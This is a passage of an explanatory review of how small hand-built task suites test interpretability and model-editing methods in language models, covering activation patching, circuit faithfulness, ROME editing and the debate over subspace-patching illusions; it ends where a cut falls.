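# What small, hand-built task suites can show about the robustness of interpretability and editing methods in language models

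## The methods, and the tasks they are tested on

Interpretability researchers try to explain a language model's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. Model editing changes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the model gives a new answer about one chosen fact and otherwise behaves as before. Researchers in both fields test their methods mainly on small task suites they write themselves. A typical task asks the model to finish a sentence about a landmark or pick the correct one of two names, and a suite may contain four or six such tasks. To judge how far the results apply to other prompts, tasks and models, one has to know what the methods measure and why the tasks are designed as they are.

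### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. A common word is usually one token, while rarer words and long numbers split into several, and where they split matters a lot for the tasks below. Almost all current language models are transformers, which convert each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so the vector at the last word can include information about a name ten words earlier. The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

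Heads and MLP blocks add their output to the vector they read, and researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. It is the shared channel through which the components exchange information, in the description of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the vector at position *i* after layer *l* is

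$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *a* is the output of the attention heads and *m* the output of the MLP block. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function (the softmax) converts them into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, one can ask how much a single component added to a particular logit. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model on which much of this research runs, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks in all.

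### Activation patching

Suppose one wants to know which parts of a model supply "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in". The obvious experiment is to switch parts off and see what breaks. The trouble, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out, is that the model's activations (the internal values it computes on a given input) also encode that the text is English and that it states a fact about a location. Switching off a part that handles any of this will spoil the answer too. Activation patching narrows the question by comparing two runs that differ in one respect:

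1. Choose a matched pair. Here the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome", and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in", with the answer "Paris".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one MLP block at the landmark's last token, with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual.
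5. Measure how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".
6. Repeat for every component of interest.

If patching a component moves the answer most of the way from one prompt's answer to the other's, that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The choice of pair limits what the experiment can find. If the second prompt had been the same sentence in Italian, patching would have located the components that register the language. If the two prompts had ended with "in the city of" and "in the country of", it would have located the components that select which attribute to recall. Patching does not detect components that behave the same way on both prompts, even if they are necessary for producing the answer.

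Denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run, as above, and tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run and tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If the correct answer requires components A and B together, restoring A alone doesn't recover it, but corrupting A alone is enough to lose it. If either component is sufficient, restoring A recovers the answer, but corrupting A alone has no visible effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that both structures can occur in real transformers, for instance where backup heads take over from damaged ones.

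The usual measure for step 5 is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, here logit("Rome") − logit("Paris"). A difference of 3.56 on one prompt means the model gives the right answer about 35 times the probability of the wrong one, since e^3.56 ≈ 35. The measure ignores components that raise both cities' logits equally, and it suits a model whose parts add their outputs together. However, a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

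### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of patching that needs no second prompt. In the clean run, the model processes the start of a true statement, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". The corrupted run uses the same words but adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. The third run keeps the noise but restores the clean value at one position and layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carried information about the fact.

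Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express the recovery as a fraction:

$$\text{restored fraction} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", they report a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" in the clean run and 0.001 with noise added to the subject. If the run with one restored state gave 0.400 (an invented value), the fraction would be (0.400 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.399 / 0.922, or about 0.43. A fraction of 0 would mean that restoring the state had no effect, and 1 that it recovered all of the original probability.

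Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) across 1,000 facts that it completes correctly. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token, over runs of ten neighbouring layers, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name. A claim like this, about which parts of a model are responsible for a behaviour, is called a localisation. Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that how sharp a localisation is depends on settings such as the type of corruption.

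### Circuits, faithfulness and overlap

Patching components one by one gives a list of important parts. Claiming to have found a circuit is more ambitious, because a circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out the task. To define a circuit exactly, researchers represent the model as a graph. Attention heads and MLP blocks are the nodes, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that takes its output as input. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) counted 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and looked for circuits with 1–2% of them.

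To test a circuit, one runs the model on clean prompts but feeds every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted run. If the circuit does the work, the answers should survive. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define the score as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the performance measure, usually the logit difference, *C* is the circuit, *M* the full model, and ∅ the model with every component corrupted. With invented scores of 3 for the full model, −1 for the fully corrupted one and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3/4. The score can exceed 1. Some heads push against the right answer, and a circuit that omits them may do better than the model it is supposed to explain.

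Published figures do not all follow this formula. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the best-known circuit, described in *Interpretability in the Wild*, by tracing how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. The circuit has 26 attention heads and reached 87% of the model's performance, but that figure is the circuit's score divided by the model's, which would be 2/3 instead of 3/4 in the invented example. The two measures are equal when the fully corrupted model scores zero. Wang and colleagues also replaced the excluded heads' outputs with averages, whereas Hanna and colleagues insert values from a corrupted prompt.

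A faithful circuit may still leave out parts that the model uses. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. They added these backup heads to the circuit and then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the model differently. Their circuit explains the task well but is incomplete by this test, since the worst sets produced a gap in logit difference of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

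To compare two circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard overlap, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number found in either:

$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits of 1,000 edges each that share 600 have 1,400 distinct edges between them, so their overlap is 600/1,400, or about 0.43. Overlap measures only how similar the circuits are. Hanna and colleagues found circuits that shared most of their components with a reference circuit but were less faithful than other circuits, and concluded that overlap cannot substitute for faithfulness.

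### Editing a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues then tested their localisation by editing the model's weights. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is a locate-then-edit method that changes one matrix, the second matrix *W* of the MLP block, in the layer that causal tracing picks out. It treats *W* as a memory that maps a key *k*, a vector representing a subject, to a value *Wk*, a vector encoding what the model associates with that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps.

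It first computes the key *k*\* by feeding the model the subject's name after a number of short random texts and averaging the activation that enters *W* at the name's last token. It then searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token. A penalty in the search discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the tower does not turn into something else along the way. Finally it writes the pair into the matrix:

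$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Here *C* = *KK*ᵀ, where *K* contains the keys that the layer ordinarily receives. Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* cancels the denominator and leaves *Wk*\* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) = *v*\*, so the new association holds exactly. Among all matrices for which it holds, this one disturbs the stored associations least in the least-squares sense.

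The edit still shifts the output for any other key *k*, by Λ multiplied by the number (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*. This number is large when *k* resembles *k*\*, so one would expect an edit to affect similar subjects most. The edit also works in only one direction. A model edited to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" needs a second edit before it will name the Space Needle as a landmark of Paris. Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the effect in their traces, though Hase and colleagues dispute that tracing is a useful guide to which layer to edit.

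### How the standard tasks are built

The 26-head circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI). A prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates with slots for names, places and objects, and filled the slots at random with single-token words. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) expands this to 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, with 10,000 prompts in each split of the data, all of which follow the same rule.

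IOI has several corrupted versions. Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the sentence, which removes the repetition. Hanna and colleagues changed the second "John" to a third name, leaving "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Zhang and Nanda changed it to "Mary", so that "John" became the right answer. Each version removes different information, so they can point to different heads.

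GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI depends on how it is measured. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. Part of the gap probably comes from scoring, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank a third word, such as "the", above both.

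*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduces the greater-than task, which has a single template. Given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 41. The noun comes from a list of 120 things that have a duration, the century ranges from 11 to 17, and the final two digits of the start year range from 02 to 98. GPT-2 splits most years in this range into two two-digit tokens but treats "1700" and some other common years as one token, so the researchers excluded the single-token years, along with the highest and lowest remaining year of each century. Corrupted prompts replace the last two digits of the start year with "01". The measure is the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones, and GPT-2 small averages 81.7%.

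In docstring completion, the prompt is a Python function with several named arguments, followed by an unfinished docstring, the text that describes each argument in turn. The docstring has covered the first arguments, and the model must produce the name of the next one. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak devised the task in 2023 to study a four-layer transformer without MLP blocks. Zhang and Nanda reused it alongside IOI and greater-than to compare patching settings.

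The factual recall task uses triples of subject, relation and object, written (*s*, *r*, *o*), such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). Each relation has a few sentence templates with a slot for the subject, and the object is the answer. Causal tracing can use these prompts unchanged. Patching with a second prompt requires two subjects that have the same number of tokens, fit the same sentence and have different answers. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 such pairs.

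The same triples underlie CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues made to evaluate ROME. It has 21,919 records, about 645 for each relation. Each record contains a true triple, a false object to replace the true one (say, Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower), two rewordings of the prompt, and about ten neighbourhood prompts, which ask about other subjects with the same true answer, such as the Louvre. The efficacy score is the share of cases in which the false object is more probable than the true one after the edit. The paraphrase score applies the same test to the rewordings, and the neighbourhood score is the share of neighbourhood prompts for which the true object is still more probable. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0, 96.4 and 75.4, with a harmonic mean of 89.2.

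zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older question-answering dataset that researchers adapted for editing. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 of its records, each with a fact to edit, one rewording and one unrelated fact. The unrelated facts come from anywhere in the dataset, which makes them a poor detector of damage. MEND, a rival editor that trains a second network to predict the weight change, left accuracy on them at 24.1%, against 24.2% for the unedited model. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts the same editor scored 37.9, against 78.1 before editing. A reader who saw only the zsRE figure would have called MEND harmless.

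### Why the suites stay small

These task suites are small largely because of the methods they test. Patching copies a value from a position in one prompt to the same position in another, so the two prompts must line up token by token while differing in one respect. Such pairs are easy to make by swapping first names but much harder to make from free text, where changing one fact tends to change the sentence around it.

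Answers also have to be short. A logit difference compares two tokens at one position, so task builders use single-token names and numbers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition in locating circuits, specifies IOI names that are single tokens in every model tested. The logit difference has no obvious equivalent for answers that take a paragraph or that readers might reasonably dispute.

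The model must also be able to do the task. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that low performance suggests the mechanism is absent or poorly defined, in which case there is nothing to locate. Hanna and colleagues chose the six tasks in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* with this in mind, leaving out tasks that were too hard for GPT-2 small. In one task, which asks for the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), they kept only the 198 prompts on which the model did well enough. This is sensible, but it means that the methods are tested mostly on behaviour that is already reliable.

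A larger model does not always do better. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that GPT-2 small scores 100% on greater-than, while Llama-3-8B, which is more than sixty times larger, scores 0.0%. Llama-3 splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so a prompt that stops after the first two digits presumably gives it an input that never occurred in its training. The failure comes from the template and doesn't indicate whether the model can compare years.

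Manual checking adds to the work. Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the IOI circuit with an automatic rule that flagged any head whose patching effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. The rule flagged one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output when they used logit difference as the measure. They concluded that a full account had required inspecting much of the circuit by hand and using a finer form of patching that follows single paths between components. Computation is less of an obstacle than it was, because edge attribution patching, a gradient-based shortcut, estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass.

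Researchers also choose tasks partly because others have used them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* lists the existing literature, which allows results to be compared, among its reasons for choosing IOI, along with the task's single-token answer and controlled templates. Each study that chooses a task for this reason makes it more attractive to later researchers.

### What "robust" can mean

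Researchers call a result robust when it survives some change, but the word is of little use unless they specify the change. Robustness across prompts means that the result holds on new examples of the same task. The mildest test puts new names into old templates. A harder test uses variants, which keep the rule but change the wording, difficulty or subject matter. Heimersheim and Nanda insist that a patching result is evidence of the model's behaviour only on the distribution of prompts used to obtain it.

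A result is robust across settings if it holds when the experimenter's choices change but the task and model stay the same. These choices include whether to corrupt the prompt with noise or by swapping a name, whether to measure logit difference or probability, and whether to restore one layer or ten. If a localisation moves when these choices change, it may reflect the procedure as much as the model.

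Tests across several tasks usually evaluate the method rather than a particular finding. For example, they can check whether the procedure that found the IOI circuit would also find a faithful circuit for arithmetic, though the IOI circuit itself is not expected to do arithmetic. A single task cannot show this. A circuit sometimes recurs across tasks, as when Hanna and colleagues found related tasks that activated their greater-than circuit, but this is a discovery about the model and does not show how well the search method works in general.

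A result is robust across models if the finding still holds, or the method still works, in another network. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that act directly on the output. The corresponding heads in GPT-2 small attend to the two names, but some of those in GPT-2 medium did not.

A study can do well on some of these counts and not address another. Meng and colleagues repeated their traces with several kinds of noise and on models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters. The effects remained concentrated at the subject's last token, although the peak layers differed between models. All of those traces used factual recall, and they wrote that they had not investigated logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

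## Which claims a few tasks can establish

A suite of five tasks can settle some claims about a method but not others. Suppose a researcher has a new method for finding circuits in GPT-2 small and compares it with an older one. Before running either method, she decides that a method succeeds on a task if it finds a circuit with at most 2% of the model's edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.80. The faithfulness scores below are invented.

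| Task | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Greater-than | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the table" → "are") | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Factual recall | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.78 |

She might want to make any of five claims:

1. The new method works somewhere.
2. It fails somewhere, so it does not always work.
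3. It beats the older method on these tasks.
4. It works on most tasks of this kind.
5. It works in general.

### What the five scores prove

The researcher's IOI score alone shows that the method works on at least one task, provided the test is sound. If random circuits of the same size also scored 0.90 on IOI, her 0.91 would be very weak evidence that the method works.

If success was possible, the low score on factual recall shows that the method fails on at least one task. But if GPT-2 small spreads its recall of facts over a tenth of its edges, no circuit within the 2% limit can reach 0.80, and the low score reflects the model rather than the method. A researcher can rule this out by using another method to find a circuit within the limit that scores 0.85, which would show that the original method missed it. Llama-3's score of zero on greater-than is a real example of a failure that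 isn't evidence against the method, because the task template split the year at a point where Llama-3's tokeniser does not.

The new method also beats the older one on these tasks, with a higher score on four of the five and a higher mean. If each task has enough prompts to make the differences reliable, this result holds for these five tasks, but not necessarily for others. If the category task were replaced with a second factual recall task with the same scores as the first, the means would be 0.75 for the new method and 0.76 for the older one. Which method wins on average depends on the choice of tasks, so a reader can infer little from the ranking about how the methods would compare on a sixth task.

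To claim that the method works on most tasks of this kind, the researcher has to define the kind and explain how the five tasks represent it. Four successes out of five wouldn't establish the claim even if the tasks had been drawn at random, because a method that worked on only half of all tasks of this kind would do at least this well 19% of the time. Such margins are calculated properly in a later section. Her tasks also weren't drawn at random. She picked them because GPT-2 small does them reliably and they have one-token answers, so at best they represent tasks with those two properties.

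"It works in general" could mean that the method always works, which the factual recall score already refutes. It could also mean that the method usually works across the tasks and models people care about. That extends the claim about most tasks to a much larger population, of which five tasks in one 2019 model are a tiny and unrepresentative sample.

### One failure against any number of successes

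One sound failure disproves the universal claim that a method succeeds on every task. Even a thousand successes can't prove it unless they cover every task, because the method could still fail on the next one. A single success is enough to prove the weaker claim that a method works on at least one task, and failures can't disprove that claim while any task remains untested.

Small suites are better at refuting universal claims than at confirming them, because one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. They don't have this advantage with weaker claims. One failure does not refute "works on most tasks", and people who recommend a method seldom claim that it always works. A critic with a single counterexample must therefore show that somebody relied on the universal claim. People often do so without stating it. For example, anyone who infers that a component stores a fact because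 patching it changes the answer assumes that patching never misleads in this way, or at least that it doesn't in this case.

A proof of concept is evidence that a method can work, or can fail, in at least one stated setting, whereas a definitive assessment is evidence of how often, or how well, a method works across a stated population of tasks and models. The researcher's suite provides two proofs of concept, one of success and one of failure. Her comparison with the older method is complete for the five tasks, but it becomes part of a definitive assessment only if those tasks represent some population. Even fifty tasks wouldn't be enough if they were chosen for convenience, because they would represent only convenient tasks.

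### A proof of concept and its scope

Bahador (2025) labels *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* a "proof of concept" in its subtitle. Bahador fine-tuned GPT-2 on 9,958 abstracts of medical papers about epilepsy, then patched activations from a prompt with a correct answer into one with a wrong answer. The results cover two questions: what "IEDs" are (interictal epileptiform discharges, abnormal electrical patterns between seizures) and what their presence is associated with. Bahador concludes that factual knowledge is more localised and associative knowledge more distributed.

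The study's discussion section limits its scope to epilepsy abstracts and GPT-2, and warns that activation patching can give false positives. The study could support a claim such as "in this fine-tuned model, patching this layer shifts the preference between these two answers". But it used only one question for each of two kinds of knowledge, and patched different layers for each, so it could not support a general contrast between the two kinds.

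The figures also need correcting. For the association question, the logit difference was 0.76 in the clean run, −0.34 in the corrupted run and 0.43 after patching the first feedforward layer. Bahador reports this as 56% recovery, but (0.43 + 0.34)/(0.76 + 0.34) is 70%. Another patch on the same question moved the difference from −1.4626 to −0.0899, against a clean value of 0.1261. This is a recovery of about 86%, and the reported 13.6% is the share left unrecovered. For the definition question, patching the final output layer restored 100%, but this was certain in advance because that layer's output is the logits, so the patch copies the clean run's answer. The contrast between localised and distributed knowledge therefore fails even for these two questions. Scope statements protect against overgeneralising, but a reader still has to check that the result holds within the stated scope.

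### Generalising by mechanism

Researchers can also get from a few cases to a wider claim without sampling more tasks, by working out why a result occurred and then asking where else the same conditions hold. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue this way in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* about subspace patching, a finer form of activation patching.

Subspace patching replaces only the part of a component's activation that lies along a chosen direction, on the theory that a model represents a feature, such as which of two names came first, as a direction in its activations. For a direction **v** of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

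$$\mathbf{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{act}_B + (\mathbf{v}^{T}\mathbf{act}_A - \mathbf{v}^{T}\mathbf{act}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Researchers often find **v** with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction that changes the output as desired when patched. But a direction with this effect may not be where the model stores the feature.

Makelov and colleagues built a tiny linear network in which that conclusion fails. It multiplies a number *x* by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values, then combines them with the weights (0, 2, 1). The hidden values are (*x*, 0, *x*), so the output is 0·*x* + 2·0 + 1·*x* = *x*. The network copies its input through the third hidden value alone. The first value varies with the input but is disconnected from the output because its outgoing weight is 0. The second is strongly connected to the output but dormant,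 because it is 0 for every input.

Take an input of 1 and patch in activations from an input of 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second combined, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, patching the direction that combines the first two values works as well as patching the third value, even though neither of the first two has any effect alone. The two inputs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, entirely because of the disconnected value. The patch adds that difference along the direction, which adds 2 to each of the two values. The dormant value becomes 2, which no input could produce, and its outgoing weight turns this into the missing 4.

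Patching from *x*′ into *x* along this direction gives 2·(*x*′ − *x*)/2 + *x* = *x*′. The patch succeeds for every pair of inputs, so a larger test set would not expose the problem.

### The two settings in GPT-2

A transformer's MLP block has many dimensions in which the same effect can occur. In GPT-2 small, the block expands to 3,072 hidden values and its second matrix reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation, or three quarters, have no effect on the block's output. One can split any direction into a disconnected part and a part that affects the output, then patch again using only the second part. If the patch's effect mostly disappears, the disconnected part was responsible for it.

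Makelov and colleagues first tried this on IOI. In the known circuit, four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal encoding the repeated name's position, and later heads read it. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction there that reduced the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one by 46.7%. A reduction above 100% would mean that the model prefers the wrong name on average. For comparison, they also looked for a direction in the residual stream after the same layer, which any signal from the earlier heads at that position has to pass through.

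| Reduction in logit difference from patching | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The block probably does not supply the position signal, since replacing everything in it has the opposite effect. The direction had also passed a test on unseen names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting to particular sentences does not explain the result.

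The other setting was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report a sample of 40 pairs of facts from 8 relations. For each pair, they trained a direction to make the model give one subject's answer for the other, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. Patching along these directions often worked, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

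This matters for editing too, because any such patch implies a rank-one weight change with the same effect on the block's output at that token. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits by interventions on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the interventions achieved less than a thousandth of the possible gain in the new answer's probability. So an edit can succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, which would explain the mismatch between tracing and editing that Hase and colleagues observed.

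### How common the effect should be

Two settings are too few to estimate how often the effect occurs. Makelov and colleagues instead argue that it should be possible whenever two components communicate through the residual stream and there is an MLP block between them that the task does not use. Circuits often contain such unused blocks, since most tasks studied so far involve only a few components. The argument depends on two directions inside the block.

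The first direction must be able to change the answer. Suppose the components communicate along a direction **r** in the residual stream. The block's second matrix *W* has full rank and more inputs than outputs, so some hidden direction **u** satisfies *W***u** = **r**. Moving the hidden activation along **u** therefore adds **r** to the residual stream, where the later component reads it. In all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, almost all the singular values of *W* are well above zero, which supports the assumption that *W* has full rank.

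The second must carry the information without affecting the output. The feature enters the block through the residual stream, but it must survive the nonlinear function and remain readable in the disconnected dimensions. Makelov and colleagues prove that it will if these steps preserve the geometry of the activations exactly. In GPT-2 small, the steps preserve it roughly, with an *r*² of about 0.8 or higher in every layer except the first. In a related test, the researchers shifted the residual stream by a hundredth of its length in one of two opposite directions, and a simple classifier identified the direction from the whole hidden activation 87% of the time.

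A further experiment fits the argument well. It gave a block in the same position random weights, trained a direction on that block's activations, and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the direction in the real block did. The effect evidently required only the block's position between the two components, not what the block had learned.

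The argument is good evidence that such directions exist in GPT-2 small, and it applies to any model where one can check the same premises, which is easier than finding a circuit for each new task. But the premises don't determine how many published subspaces depend on a dormant pathway, which is what practitioners most need to know. A direction may exist and have only a small effect, or a search may find a better one, as DAS did in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues write of the phenomenon's prevalence, "We do not prove this", and call their reasoning an informal argument.

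### The reply

In January 2024, several of the researchers who developed DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the paper it answers. Wu and colleagues agree that the pattern will be common but deny that it is an illusion.

Their main objection is that the test also rejects the direction everyone accepts. In the linear network, the third hidden value, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and an effective part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the effective part alone gives 1.8, so only 20% of the change remains. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40%, which makes it look better. But both percentages depend on leaving the effective part at its reduced length. If it is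 rescaled to length 1, as in the code Makelov and colleagues used, patching gives the full 5 for both directions. Either way, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network.

Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the labels are artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. They argue that the equivalent rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the activations of an MLP block with those of other components, which have different functions. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether blocks and heads are the right units of explanation. If they are, a block that contributes nothing as a whole does not hold the feature. If any direction can serve as a unit, the block may hold two signals that normally cancel and that the patch has separated.

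Wu and colleagues also question the experiments because the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of IOI cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They add, correctly, that a percentage reduction in logit difference can mislead, since a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as about 50%. But GPT-2 small starts from a mean logit difference of about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction cuts the odds in favour of the right name by a factor of about five. Their own results also show that a low flip rate proves little about one component. When they trained a direction on each layer-8 attention head separately, every head scored 0%, including the two that they, like Wang and colleagues, consider most important for the signal.

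Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so DAS only had to find a direction that produced the other prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues expect that such directions would not generalise to other facts. Makelov and colleagues also say that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. The experiment therefore shows a risk of training DAS carelessly, but it is a poor guide to directions trained with care.

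The IOI result refutes the claim that a block must supply a feature in normal operation whenever patching a direction inside it changes the answer. Both groups accept that the layer-8 MLP contributes little or nothing to the position signal. The easiest precaution for anyone building a suite is to patch the whole component too, and to be suspicious if patching the direction changes the answer but patching the component does not.

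### The dispute over toy problems

All of this evidence comes from tasks that researchers chose for convenience. Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, complains that much of the field's progress has been on "streetlight" projects with cherrypicked models and tasks, and that the field has produced few tools that engineers would use. To test methods on problems their users had not selected, Casper trained two small networks on secret labelling rules and challenged others to recover them.

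Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first challenge, an image classifier, so thoroughly that Casper called it a clear win for the field. For the second, a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes, they explained how the model worked but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from it. The network seemed to label each point by interpolating from its neighbours. Casper suspects that hand-picked tasks have encouraged researchers to expect every network to contain a tidy program. Both challenges were toys, as Casper says, but having someone other than the solver set them was enough to produce a less favourable result.

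A reader commenting on the post defended toy problems because they are cheap, open to more people, and can isolate one difficulty at a time. The reader added that new methods often perform too poorly at first to justify a large investment, and that researchers can discard the ones that don't scale. Many in the field agree that the methods are immature. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) hold that the methods still need both conceptual and practical improvement. Casper replied to the reader that toy problems, cherrypicking and a lack of scalability had helped to make the field relatively unproductive. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a co-author of the reply to Makelov and colleagues, likewise urges work on problems that matter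 "rather than choosing only toy problems".

The defence is right about proofs of concept. A chosen task can show that a method works in at least one case, and testing on an easy task is a sensible way to find out that a method fails. Casper's complaint applies when someone uses the same tasks to claim that a method usually works. Selection then matters a great deal, because a paper that reports only five successes looks the same whether the researchers made five attempts or twenty. Discarding methods that don't scale also depends on someone running larger tests, and researchers have little reason to do that if their field rewards new methods on familiar tasks.

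## Choosing the tasks

Whether a few tasks can support a claim about most tasks of some kind depends on how they were chosen. In survey statistics, the population is all the tasks the claim covers. To sample from it, a researcher needs a list of all of them. A random draw gives each task on the list a known chance of selection, for instance by numbering the tasks and having a computer pick ten numbers at random. A convenience sample is whatever tasks are easy to get, such as those with published code.

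Tasks drawn at random differ from those left out only by chance, and one can calculate how large the difference is likely to be. Tasks chosen for convenience may also differ in some way that affects the result, and no formula corrects for that. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 7.0% used only random sampling to choose their items and 12.3% used only convenience sampling. It gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME is a poor guide to its performance with larger numbers, and adding more problems from the same exam wouldn't help.

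### Why nobody can list every task

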